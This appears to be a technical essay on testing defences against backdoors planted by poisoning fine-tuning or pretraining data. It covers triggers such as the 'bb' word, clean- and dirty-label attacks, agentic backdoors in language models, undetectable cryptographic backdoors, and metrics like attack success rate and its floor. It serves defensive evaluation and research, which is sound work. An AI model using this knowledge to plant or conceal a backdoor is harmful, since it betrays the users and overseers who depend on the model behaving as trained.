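# Testing backdoor defences for neural networks on clean and poisoned fine-tuning data

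## What a backdoor is and what "backdoor-free" would mean

A backdoor is behaviour that a neural network learns in training and shows only when an input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, word, phrase or style that an attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs the network works as its owner expects. The idea goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which built a classifier of US street signs that read stop signs as speed limits when they had a sticker the size of a Post-it note on them. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) analysed 183 papers on defences, published between 2018 and 2025. Some of these defences are meant to produce a model without a backdoor even when the attacker's examples are still in the training data.

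### How a few altered examples create a backdoor

A neural network turns an input into an output using a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training runs the network on examples with known answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the average error. It now usually happens in two stages. In pretraining, an organisation with a lot of computing power trains a network on a huge general collection, for instance by having it predict missing words in ordinary text. In fine-tuning, someone else takes that base model and continues training it on a much smaller tuning set for one task. According to Gu and colleagues, fine-tuning an image model takes a few hours on a single graphics processor, while training one from scratch takes weeks on many. Because fine-tuning is so much faster, people routinely build on models and data from strangers.

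Suppose a company wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative. It downloads a base model and collects 10,000 labelled reviews from the web. An attacker has picked 500 negative reviews from this collection, inserted the meaningless word "bb" into each and changed their labels to "positive". Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used nearly this set-up in *Setting the Trap*. They inserted "bb" into 5% of the training examples from SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews.

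The word "bb" is the trigger. "Positive" is the target class, the output that the attacker wants for any input with the trigger in it. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered, here 500 out of 10,000, or 5%; Tang and colleagues give 1–10% as the typical range. In symbols, let *D* be the original data, *S* the subset that the attacker chose, *T* the operation that inserts the trigger, and *t* the target class. The altered copies and the poisoned set *P* are then

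S′ = { (T(x), t) : (x, y) ∈ S }

P = (D − S) ∪ S′

and the poisoning rate is |S| / |D|. Not every attack swaps examples in this way. In *BadNets* the altered copies went in on top of the originals, so that a nominal 5% would come to about 4.8% of the enlarged set. The difference is small, but it is one reason to check how a paper counts before comparing its rates with another's.

Fine-tuning now lowers the average error over *P*. On the 9,500 untouched reviews, it can do this only by teaching the model to tell praise from complaint. The 500 altered reviews are complaints labelled "positive", and nothing in their meaning supports that label, but they all contain "bb", which none of the untouched reviews do. A rule of the form "if the text contains *bb*, answer positive" removes the error on the altered reviews without adding any on the others. The model therefore learns both the task and the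 rule. Gu and colleagues could see such rules inside their networks. A classifier of handwritten digits had developed filters in its first layer that responded to the trigger, and the street-sign network had groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that were active only when the sticker was present.

### Why ordinary test accuracy does not reveal it

Before using the classifier, the company measures its accuracy on reviews that it held back from training. If a share *r* of those reviews contains the trigger, the measured accuracy is

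A = (1 − r) · A(clean) + r · A(triggered)

Ordinary reviewers do not write "bb", so *r* is practically zero, and so is the second term, however badly the model does on triggered text. Even if one test review in a thousand contained the word, getting all of those reviews wrong would lower accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on poisoned film reviews without any defence, it classified 94.61% of ordinary test reviews correctly and gave the attacker's label to 100% of those containing the trigger. In *BadNets*, the backdoored digit classifiers' error rates on clean images were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and some were slightly lower.

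A backdoor can be harder to notice than other kinds of data poisoning. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusager, 2026) compares a backdoor with plain label flipping, which gives random wrong labels to unaltered inputs. With 20% of the handwritten digits poisoned, label flipping lowered a logistic regression model's accuracy from 90.05% to 83.00%. With the backdoor, accuracy was 89.80%, and the model gave the attacker's label to 98.84% of images containing the trigger. Logistic regression is about as simple as a classifier can be, so the attack does not depend on a deep network. In the worst of the paper's runs, the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points, which a company with no unpoisoned model for comparison would hardly notice.

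The opposite mistake is to look only at the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs from outside the target class that get the attacker's output. If that output is "positive", a classifier that answers "positive" to every review has an ASR of 100% but no backdoor. The definition in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) therefore requires the attacker's output to appear when the trigger is present and not when it is absent.

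### The attacks that tests use

The film-review attack is a dirty-label attack because it changes the labels of the altered examples. Anyone who read those 500 reviews would see complaints marked as praise. A clean-label attack leaves the labels correct. In the example, the attacker would add "bb" only to reviews that were already positive, so a human checker would find nothing wrong except an odd word.

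Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out. A positive review is already easy to classify from its text, so learning a rule about the trigger "bb" helps little in training. *BadNets*-style attacks avoid this problem because they use wrong labels, which only the trigger can predict. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) addressed it by slightly perturbing the poisoned images, so that they were hard to classify without the trigger but still looked correctly labelled. A survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), treats clean-label and dirty-label attacks as the two main families, but Abad and colleagues found that the vast majority of defence papers test only against dirty-label attacks. Those papers therefore provide little evidence that their results apply to clean-label attacks.

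A trigger can be fixed, like "bb", which is the same in every review, or input-specific, changing from one input to the next. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a generator that makes a separate pattern for each image, and trained the backdoor so that a pattern made for one image would not work on another. For text, *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) used a language model to write an extra sentence that fits each input. A tester needs the generator to measure such an attack, because no single stored trigger represents it.

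Four image attacks come up again and again:

- BadNets stamps a small fixed pattern on the image and changes the label.
- Blended, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), mixes a pattern faintly into the whole picture; 115 poisoned images were enough for a success rate above 97%.
- *WaNet* (2021) bends the image very slightly, with a smooth distortion that people rarely spot.
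- *Narcissus* (2022) is a clean-label attack that needs only some examples of the target class and alters 0.05% of the training data or less.

Text has its own set:

- The word attack inserts a rare token, such as "bb", or "cf" in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), where the attacker plants the backdoor in the base model and it survives the victim's fine-tuning.
- The sentence attack adds a fixed sentence; Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, reached about 95% success on film reviews with 1% poisoning.
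- The style attack rewrites the text in a recognisable manner, for example that of the Bible or of poetry, as *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes it.
- The syntax attack, from Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, paraphrases the text into a rare sentence structure, such as one that opens with a subordinate clause.

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (November 2026) still tests a defence against word, phrase and syntax triggers. These go into 10% of the training examples from outside the target class, which is less than 10% of the whole training set. The paper calls the word attack "BadNet", after the image attack, which can confuse readers of both literatures.

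### Three readings of "backdoor-free"

Tang and colleagues wanted a fine-tuning method that produces a "backdoor-free model" "no matter whether the fine-tuning dataset contains poisoned samples". Their honeypot method attaches a small extra classifier to absorb the backdoor, and the user discards this classifier afterwards. Backdoor-resistant tuning of this sort is meant to teach a model the task, but not the backdoor, from a tuning set that may be poisoned. Repair is instead meant to remove a backdoor that a model already has, usually by tuning the model on a small set of trusted clean data.

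Both kinds of defence lead to the claim that the finished model is "backdoor-free". This can mean that the known trigger no longer works, that no trigger works, or that the model behaves like one never trained on poisoned data.

On the known-trigger reading, a classifier is backdoor-free if it still labels negative reviews as negative after the company inserts "bb" into them. Some errors are allowed, because a classifier without a backdoor also mislabels some negative reviews as positive. This is the weakest reading, and a classifier that satisfies it could still have a backdoor that responds to something close to the original trigger. An attacker who wants an image trigger to survive compression or resizing must choose one that still works after small changes. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) treats this robustness as a standard assumption. If it holds, the pattern that the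 tester has on file is one of several similar patterns that activate the backdoor, and a defence could disable that pattern while the others still work.

The any-trigger reading avoids this problem but is too strict, because even models trained normally on clean data can fail it. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 315 "natural backdoors" in 56 such models, with at least one in every model. A natural backdoor is a fixed change to the input that reliably pushes a model to a wrong answer. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one image classifier assign 93.82% of a 50,000-image test set to a single class. In another case, which could have come from the company in the example, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped a normally trained sentiment model's verdict on 90% of test reviews.

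*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) examines the same weakness in models that process program code, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that the weakness can make a clean model look backdoored to a detector. Tao and colleagues could remove the weaknesses they studied by retraining, lowering accuracy by less than 2%. This is worthwhile, but it is general hardening that would be just as useful for a model whose training data no attacker had touched.

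There is also a limit on how far anyone could verify the any-trigger reading. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that a malicious trainer can use digital signatures to plant a backdoor with a secret key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester who lacks the key and can only query the original and backdoored models cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ.

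That trainer, however, controls the finished model, while the attacker in the film-review example controls only some of the data. Kaneko proves that this difference matters when the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, because the training run that installed the rule is then itself a way of learning it. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples of triggered and untriggered inputs as the attacker used can repeat the run and recover the rule. The company has all 500 altered reviews on its disk but does not know which ones they are, so it lacks these labelled examples. The proof does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker optimised against the trigger rule, and it concerns recovering the rule, which is a different task from detecting or removing a backdoor.

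The never-poisoned reading requires a model to be no worse than it would have been without the attack. The model doesn't have to resist every trigger, so this reading avoids the trouble with "tomatoes". *TARE* (2026) makes the requirement testable with a never-poisoned twin. This is a second model trained with the same recipe, schedule and random seed but no poison, then put through the same defence. None of the six test protocols that *TARE* audits includes such a twin.

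Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give this reading a mathematical form, which they call canonicalization. Given any model, backdoored or not, the defence must output what is essentially a draw from a fixed distribution of clean models. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to find them. Their proofs cover tasks in which the true answers are close to certain simple functions, such as linear ones or shallow decision trees. Classifying film reviews is not known to be such a task, so the twin remains the practical standard for models like the company's.

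A test with a known trigger can support only the known-trigger reading of "backdoor-free", but it can rule out all three readings if, for example, "bb" still turns most negative reviews positive and does not do so in a twin. Tang and colleagues' honeypot reduced the word trigger's success rate on SST-2 from 100% to 6.56%. This is good evidence that the word had largely stopped working, but a different trigger might still work, and without a twin it is hard to say how much of the remaining 6.56% is ordinary error. This uncertainty matters more for the style trigger, where 20.87% remained, because rewriting a review in biblical prose may well mislead a clean classifier too. Their study also does not test the other half of the promise, "no matter whether", because the poisoning rates in their comparison run from 2.5% to 12.5%, with no run on a poison-free tuning set.

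## Choosing the cases to test: clean or poisoned data, clean or poisoned starting model

A tester can set up four cases, because the base model and the tuning set can each be clean or poisoned. The poison-free tuning set that Tang and colleagues left out belongs to one of these cases. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) consider a user who downloads an image model, collects labelled pictures for a task and cannot tell whether "neither, either, or both" contain poison. Testers add the poison themselves, so they know where it is and can run each case separately.

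### The four cases

In every case, the defender can inspect and change the base model's weights and the examples in the tuning set, but does not know the trigger, the target class or which examples the attacker altered. In the table below, "ASR floor" means the attack success rate of a model never exposed to the poison, measured on the same triggered inputs.

| Case | Attacker | Defences that apply | What a pass looks like |
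|---|---|---|---|
| Clean base, clean data | Nobody | Any of them, because the user cannot rule out poison | Clean accuracy matches that of ordinary fine-tuning |
| Clean base, poisoned data | Someone who can alter part of the tuning set but controls neither the base model nor the training | Filtering out suspicious examples, backdoor-resistant tuning, repair afterwards | ASR is at its floor, and clean accuracy is close to that of a model tuned on clean data |
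| Poisoned base, clean data | Someone who trained or altered the base model, or supplied its pretraining data | Repair, before or after fine-tuning; a filter has nothing to find in the tuning set | The base model's trigger is at its floor after tuning, with little loss of clean accuracy |
| Poisoned base, poisoned data | One supplier of both, or two attackers who do not know of each other | Repair with trusted clean data, or a method that treats both model and data as suspect | Each trigger is at its own floor, with little loss of clean accuracy |

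The film-review company has a clean base model and poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker of this kind does not even know the base model's architecture. An attacker who poisons the base model can know more. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes general-purpose text models from those already fine-tuned for the user's task. An attacker who poisons a general-purpose model does not know what the user will do with it, while one who poisons a fine-tuned model can build the backdoor around the task. Testers should say which kind of base model they used.

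Fine-tuning on clean data does not necessarily weaken a backdoor in the base model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), language models with poison in 0.1% of their pretraining data went through the usual later stages of training. In one set of runs with 4-billion-parameter models, a rare string placed at random in the prompt triggered the attacker's output 1.1% of the time after pretraining, but 16.2% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. The same training without poison gave 0.0% at every stage. A tester who looked only at the base model would have seen little sign of the backdoor.

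If the base model and the tuning set are both poisoned, they can have the same trigger or different ones, and different triggers need separate measurements. Zhang and colleagues tested a traffic-sign classifier that got one backdoor from its base model and another from its tuning set. Without a defence, the first trigger worked on 99.10% of images and the second on 54.45%. Their defence, T-Core, which trains outward from a small core of data and network parts that it classifies as clean, lowered these rates to 1.10% and 5.13%.

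### Why "regardless" covers every case

A claim that a defence works regardless of poison applies to every case within the scope of its wording, so one failure refutes it. Tang and colleagues' claim is about the fine-tuning dataset, so testing it requires both clean and poisoned data, each with a clean starting model. Testing a claim about untrusted models as well as untrusted data requires all four combinations of data and starting model.

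A defence's success in one case is weak evidence that it will work in another. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) sets aside the training examples that a model learns fastest, assuming they are poisoned, and makes the model unlearn them. Zhang and colleagues had it set aside 5% of a traffic-sign fine-tuning set, or 1,960 images. When the base model was clean and the data contained BadNets poison, none of those images was poisoned. The assumption held much better when the base model already had a backdoor with the same trigger as the data. In that case, 401 of the images set aside were poisoned for one attack and 458 for another.

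Similar evidence exists for large language models. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning. Defences designed for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another.

Testers can easily forget the case without any poison because the defence has nothing to remove. All four scenarios that Zhang and colleagues tested contain poison. But a user who cannot tell whether poison is present has to apply the defence every time. If one fine-tuning set in a hundred contains poison, 99 out of a hundred users get only the defence's side effects.

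### What existing tests have in common

The nearest thing to a standard test bed for images comes from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*. The first edition of *BackdoorBench* (2022) compared 8 attacks with 9 defences. The code now includes 20 attacks and 32 defences, and the main comparison covers 12 and 16 of these. *BackdoorBench* standardises the following:

- four image datasets, with between 10 and 200 classes
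- four network architectures, each with a basic training recipe
- poisoning rates of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10%
- the clean data available to repairs based on fine-tuning, at 5% of the training set
- the formulas for clean accuracy, ASR and several combined scores.

Wu and colleagues also publish the poisoned datasets and the trained models, so others can test a new defence on the same backdoors. They report 11,492 results, fewer than the 15,360 needed to cover every combination in the main comparison. None of the five poisoning rates is zero. *TARE* traces a distortion in the reported losses in accuracy to a faulty training schedule in three of the sixteen attacks.

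For text, Cui and colleagues built a toolkit with 12 attacks and 5 defences, and their experiments include a poisoning rate of zero. In *BackdoorMBTI*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025) cover images, text and audio, and list whether each defence needs a backdoored model, clean data, poisoned data or some combination. They also add blurred or otherwise poor inputs and wrong labels, which real datasets contain. This noise made little difference to the attacks but tended to help the defences, so a test on data without it may slightly understate how well a defence works.

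Individual papers differ much more than these test beds do. Abad and colleagues took their 183 papers almost entirely from nine leading conferences on security and AI. Over 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes), and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). A typical paper used three datasets, one to three types of model and between one and five attacks. The newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attack, and about 5% reported running time. Depending on the type of conference, 65–80% reported ASR but only 39–48% reported clean accuracy, which readers need in order to check that the defence didn't ruin the model.

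Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, all on images. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K, with three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and one vision transformer (ViT-B/16). The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, whose trigger is a fixed pattern computed to push a model towards a wrong answer. The poisoning rates were 0.5, 1, 5 and 20%, and there were also runs without poison. There are 16 defences in the abstract and the list of methods, but 15 in the text. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings and acknowledge that this probably made several of them look worse than they could be.

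### Datasets and architectures

The dataset made the largest difference. On MNIST, a defence called PDB kept clean accuracy at about 99% and attack success rate (ASR) below 10%. On CIFAR-100, NAD, which repairs a model by having it imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself, did best overall. It left an ASR of about 25% on the convolutional networks, with clean accuracy between the mid-60s and mid-70s.

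On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift, which picks out a clean subset of the training data, combined a near-zero ASR with reasonable accuracy (roughly 66–80%, depending on the architecture). BadExpert kept accuracy at about 77%, but its ASR was 57–69%. I-BAU reduced accuracy to 1–2%, and NAD and Reback reduced it to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. PDB and two other defences did not finish within ten hours.

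NAD's average ASR on ImageNet-1K was close to 50%, most likely because each ruined network assigned every picture to a single class, which happened to be the target class in about half of the runs. This average therefore probably doesn't mean that half of the backdoor survived. The same explanation would account for some of the averages for NAD and Reback, such as 42.9% and 57.1%, being exactly three sevenths and four sevenths.

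The default settings mostly come from work on small datasets, so the collapse shows that these defences don't work on ImageNet-1K with those settings, but it doesn't rule out that tuning could make them work. Defences probably do perform worse on larger datasets, though, since Wu and colleagues also found that most scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on their three smaller datasets.

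The effectiveness of both defences and attacks also depends on the architecture. On CIFAR-100, the defence Trap and Replace reduced ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on the vision transformer. Wu and colleagues found that attacks with subtler, more variable triggers were generally weaker on VGG-19 than on the other networks. A low ASR on VGG-19 may therefore be partly due to the network, and measuring how much requires an undefended run on the same architecture.

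A tester also needs to say how much of the network the fine-tuning changes. Users with little computing power often freeze the base model and train only a small classifier on top. Zhang and colleagues found that a network's internal representations of poisoned and clean images are distinct after full fine-tuning but overlap when the base model is frozen. With a frozen base, a filter called Activation Clustering caught 71.92% of the images with BadNets poison and none of those with Blended poison.

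The same poisoning rate gives different numbers of poisoned examples in datasets of different sizes. SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, has 6,920 training examples in Cui and colleagues' version, so 1% is 69 examples. In AG's News, a collection of news texts, 1% is 1,080. Reporting the number of poisoned examples along with the rate avoids confusion, and also helps when papers define the rate differently. Zhang and colleagues' standard rate, for example, is "20% of the target class", which on CIFAR-10 is 1,250 of 50,000 images, or 2.5% of the whole set.

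### Triggers, labels and poisoning rates

The choice of trigger made little difference on MNIST. On CIFAR-100, NAD and PDB could reduce ASR to 1% or less for simple triggers while keeping 60–70% accuracy, but the clean-label attack Narcissus was much harder to stop. AIBD and Metasift stopped it only by reducing accuracy to single digits. Trap and Replace did better, with about 22% ASR and 53% accuracy. Testing only the hardest attack can miss failures on easier ones. For example, a defence based on clustering left BadNets, the simplest of the five attacks, with an ASR of 93.8%.

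A test therefore needs at least one dirty-label and one clean-label attack. Clean-label attacks also exist for text classifiers; *Kallima* (2022) presents one and tests it on three BERT-family language models. A clean-label attack can poison at most the examples in its target class, which make up 1% of the data in CIFAR-100. Film reviews have only two classes, so the attacker can poison a much larger share.

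Before trying any defence, the tester has to check that the attack works without one, because any defence will appear to work if the attack never installed a backdoor. In Abad and colleagues' undefended models, for example, AdvDoor failed on MNIST, with an attack success rate of at most 5.85%, and Narcissus failed on ImageNet-1K, with a rate of at most 1.72%.

A higher poisoning rate can be an easier test for a defence. Wu and colleagues found that for several repairs based on fine-tuning, the remaining ASR first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. In the label-consistent attack they examined, the model backdoored at a 5% poisoning rate already classified 99% of the clean repair data correctly, so fine-tuning had little to correct and hardly changed the weights. At 10%, the model classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the weights much more. The higher rate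 helped ABL even more clearly, because none of the 500 examples it set aside were poisoned at 5%, while all of them were at 10%.

Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 averages also move in both directions. As the poisoning rate rose from 0.5% to 20%, the average ASR after Metasift rose from 8.3% to 68.3%, while the average after PDB fell from 34.3% to 20.7%. But part of PDB's apparent improvement may come from the mix of attacks. Narcissus, one of the hardest attacks, cannot go above 1% on this dataset, so the averages for 5% and 20% leave it out. Reporting each attack separately avoids this problem.

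A test needs at least three poisoning rates. A rate of zero shows what the defence does when there is no attack. The second is the lowest rate at which the attack still installs the backdoor. A careful attacker would choose this rate, and it gives a filter the fewest poisoned examples to find. A higher rate, such as 10%, shows whether the defence can cope with more poison.

### Trusted data, settings and repeated runs

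Many repairs need trusted clean data, and the amount can determine how well they work. The 5% in *BackdoorBench* is 2,500 images on CIFAR-10, while Zhang and colleagues assume their user has none. For the film-review company, 5% would be 346 reviews, which a few people could check by hand in a day or two. If the base model is clean, a simple baseline is to discard the untrusted reviews and fine-tune on the 346 alone. A defence that does no better than this has gained nothing from the rest of the data.

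A tester can use each defence's default settings or tune them. A hurried user would keep the defaults, and using them stops a researcher from adjusting a favoured defence until it wins. But the defaults may have been chosen for a different dataset, and Wu and colleagues found that the pruning methods they examined were very sensitive to their settings. If the tester does tune, each defence should get the same effort, as Abad and colleagues recommend. The tester should not use ASR for the test trigger to choose settings, because a real defender does not have it, but can use clean accuracy or results on a different attack. The settings should stay the same in all four cases, because a user who doesn't know which case applies cannot choose settings to match it.

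One run per set-up is not enough. Wu and colleagues note that attack results often vary a lot with the random choice of examples to poison, and they found that this choice matters most at low poisoning rates. Abad and colleagues ran one set-up ten times, using BadNets at a 0.5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied widely for more than half of them. The 16.2% in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* is an average over three seeds, with results ranging from 3.9% to 26.0%. If a defence fails in 30% of runs, the chance that every run succeeds is 34% with three runs (0.7³) and under 3% with ten.

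### A minimum test plan

Suppose the film-review company wants to test a defence meant to produce a clean classifier whether or not the base model or the reviews contain poison. The plan below uses SST-2 and three attacks: a dirty-label word trigger, a dirty-label syntax trigger and a clean-label attack. Except where noted in the table, each set-up needs ten runs: one with the defence and one with ordinary fine-tuning for each of five seeds. The set of poisoned examples also changes with each seed.

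| Part of the plan | Base model | Tuning set | Set-ups | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing base models (one run each) | Clean, word trigger and syntax trigger; clean and word trigger again for each of the two extra checks | – | 7 | 7 |
| Finding the lowest working rate (one seed, no defence) | Clean | Three attacks at 0.5, 1, 2 and 5% | 12 | 12 |
| No poison | Clean | Clean | 1 | 10 |
| Poisoned data | Clean | Three attacks, each at its lowest working rate and at 10% | 6 | 60 |
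| Poisoned base | Word trigger; syntax trigger | Clean | 2 | 20 |
| Both poisoned | Word trigger | Same word trigger; syntax trigger (both at 10%) | 2 | 20 |
| Check on a larger dataset, such as AG's News | Clean; word trigger | Clean or word trigger at 5%, giving one set-up per case | 4 | 40 |
| Check on a second architecture | Clean; word trigger | Clean or word trigger at 5%, giving one set-up per case | 4 | 40 |
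| **Total** | | | | **209** |

The company should decide in advance what counts as a working attack, for instance an attack success rate (ASR) of 90% without a defence. If an attack does not reach this even with 10% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the company needs to replace it. The clean base models go through the same preparation as the poisoned ones, but without the poison, because otherwise a difference between the cases might come from the extra training. The no-poison runs with the defence then serve as never-poisoned counterparts for the other cases.

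Five seeds are a compromise, since a defence that fails in 30% of runs would have a 17% chance of passing all five. Abad and colleagues' successful experiments took about an hour and a half each on average. At that speed the whole plan would take about 13 days on one machine, though text models may be faster or slower. Each further defence adds 95 runs, because the undefended runs can be reused. If the promise covers only the tuning set, the company can download a trusted base model and skip the cases with a poisoned one, which leaves 122 runs. Neither total includes an adaptive attack, because it has to be designed for the particular defence.

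## Measuring whether the attack still works

The film-review company tests whether "bb" still makes its classifier label negative reviews as positive by measuring the attack success rate (ASR) on reviews not used in training.

### Attack success rate

Let *f* be the classifier, *T* the operation that inserts the trigger, *t* the target class and *y* the correct label of a test input *x*. Then

ASR = (number of test inputs with y ≠ t and f(T(x)) = t) / (number of test inputs with y ≠ t)

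The condition y ≠ t leaves out reviews that are already positive, because "positive" is the right answer for them with or without "bb". Suppose the company has 1,000 test reviews, half of them positive, and a classifier with no backdoor that labels 93% of each half correctly, whether or not the reviews contain "bb". It labels 35 of the 500 negative reviews "positive", so its ASR is 7%. If the company also counted the positive reviews, the 465 labelled correctly would raise the ASR to 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. A classifier with a fully working backdoor scores about 100% either way, so including the positive reviews would make a defence that had removed the backdoor completely seem to have only halved its effect.

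In general, the inflated figure is q · a + (1 − q) · ASR, where *q* is the share of test inputs in the target class and *a* is the classifier's accuracy on those inputs once they contain the trigger. With ten equally large classes, the mistake adds at most ten percentage points, and with 100 classes at most one. It therefore distorts results most in two-class tasks, which are common in tests on text.

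*BITE* (2022), which presents an attack on text classifiers, counts only test inputs from outside the target class. *DHBE* (2023) counts only those that the model also classified correctly before the tester added the trigger. In the example, this leaves 465 negative reviews and an ASR of 0%. The stricter rule removes ordinary errors, but it gives each model its own set of test inputs, which makes two defences harder to compare. It also still counts any errors that the trigger would cause in a model without a backdoor.

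### Robust accuracy

A low ASR shows that triggered inputs no longer get the attacker's label, but they may still get a wrong one. Robust accuracy, which some papers call recovery accuracy, is the share of triggered inputs from outside the target class that get their correct label:

RA = (number of test inputs with y ≠ t and f(T(x)) = y) / (number of test inputs with y ≠ t)

ASR and RA add up to at most 100%, and any shortfall is the share of triggered inputs classified into a third class. Film reviews are sorted into only two classes, so RA is 100% minus ASR and adds no information. When there are more than two classes, the tester needs both measures.

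*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) compares seven repairs on CIFAR-10 models, including one backdoored with Nguyen and Tran's attack, which makes a different pattern for each image. On that model, fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network that are hardly active on clean images and then fine-tunes the rest, reduced ASR from 98.26% to 0.04%. Clean accuracy was 91.74%, and a composite rating based on these two measures ranked fine-pruning first of the seven, with 99.11 out of 100. But RA was only 44.54%, so the trigger still made the model misclassify more than half of the images. Such errors can be dangerous even when the model doesn't give the label the attacker wanted, as when a car misreads a stop sign. Another repair, NAD, left a slightly higher ASR of 1.68% but restored the correct label for 91.12% of the images.

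*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) measures the same problem relative to the model's clean accuracy before the repair:

recovery difference ratio = (clean accuracy before repair − RA after repair) / clean accuracy before repair

The ideal score is zero, and the fine-pruned model gets (90.67 − 44.54) / 90.67, or about 51%. Across 122,236 experiments with 16 repairs, only FT-SAM and SAU combined a low median ASR with fairly consistent results, and both restored correct labels poorly. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning* (2024) also found that FT-SAM restored labels poorly when clean data were scarce. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, call this a persistent challenge for repairs based on fine-tuning.

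Some of the missing accuracy may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Wu and colleagues found that the shortfall between ASR + RA and 100% grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 through GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign) and CIFAR-100 to Tiny ImageNet. Without any attack, a ResNet-18 model in their benchmark classifies only 57.81% of Tiny ImageNet correctly, so much of the shortfall there is probably ordinary error. Ordinary error can't explain the whole pattern, because the shortfall is larger on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10 even though ordinary models are more accurate on GTSRB. The trigger can also make a picture harder to recognise. In *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, none of the seven repairs got RA above 64.20% for SIG, an attack that lays a wave pattern over the whole image. To find out how much of this loss comes from the pattern itself, a tester would need the RA of a model that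 had never learned the backdoor.

### The ASR floor

ASR needs the same comparison with a never-poisoned model, whose ASR is the floor. In the film-review example the floor was 7%, because with two classes every misclassified negative review counts as a success for the attacker. With many classes, ordinary mistakes are spread over many wrong classes, so few of them predict the target class. In Abad and colleagues' poison-free runs on CIFAR-100, average ASR after each defence was between 0.0% and 0.8%.

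The floor can be much higher when the trigger changes the whole sentence. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, trained one model on clean data and another on partly poisoned data, then ran both on the same triggered test set. They proposed the difference between the two rates as a measure of what the backdoor itself contributes. Their results for the language model BERT include the following:

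| Trigger | Dataset | ASR, clean model | ASR, poisoned model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | SST-2 (film reviews) | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 |
| Sentence structure | SST-2 | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 |
| Sentence structure | AG's News | 6.02% | 94.09% | 88.07 |
| Biblical style | SST-2 | 79.98% | 94.70% | 14.72 |
| Poetic style | SST-2 | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.90 |
| Poetic style | HateSpeech | 88.55% | 90.04% | 1.49 |

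The poetry attack on SST-2 has a success rate of 93.35%, but a model that had never seen a poisoned example already gave the attacker's label 79.45% of the time. Shen and colleagues suggest two reasons. Automatic rewriting can produce sentences unlike anything in the training data, as they found for 21.1% of the poetic test sentences. It can also change the meaning so that the attacker's label becomes correct. One rewritten sentence reads "this is the great work of polanski", which a classifier would be right to call positive.

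They conclude that earlier work greatly overestimated the style attacks. That is a fair criticism of the raw rates, but subtracting the clean model's rate is also biased, because ASR cannot exceed 100%. The clean model's rate was 79.45%, so even a perfect backdoor could add only 20.55 points. The poetry backdoor added 13.90. If it also kept the clean model's mistakes, it flipped about two thirds of the sentences that the clean model got right. Reporting the rates for both models lets readers calculate either the difference or this fraction.

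A floor from one test doesn't apply to another. The honeypot defence's 20.87% for the style trigger on SST-2 is far below Shen and colleagues' floor of roughly 80% for the same dataset. A defence is unlikely to make a model so much more resistant to the trigger than a clean one, so the two tests probably differed in some other way, such as the rewriting tool, the target class or the base model.

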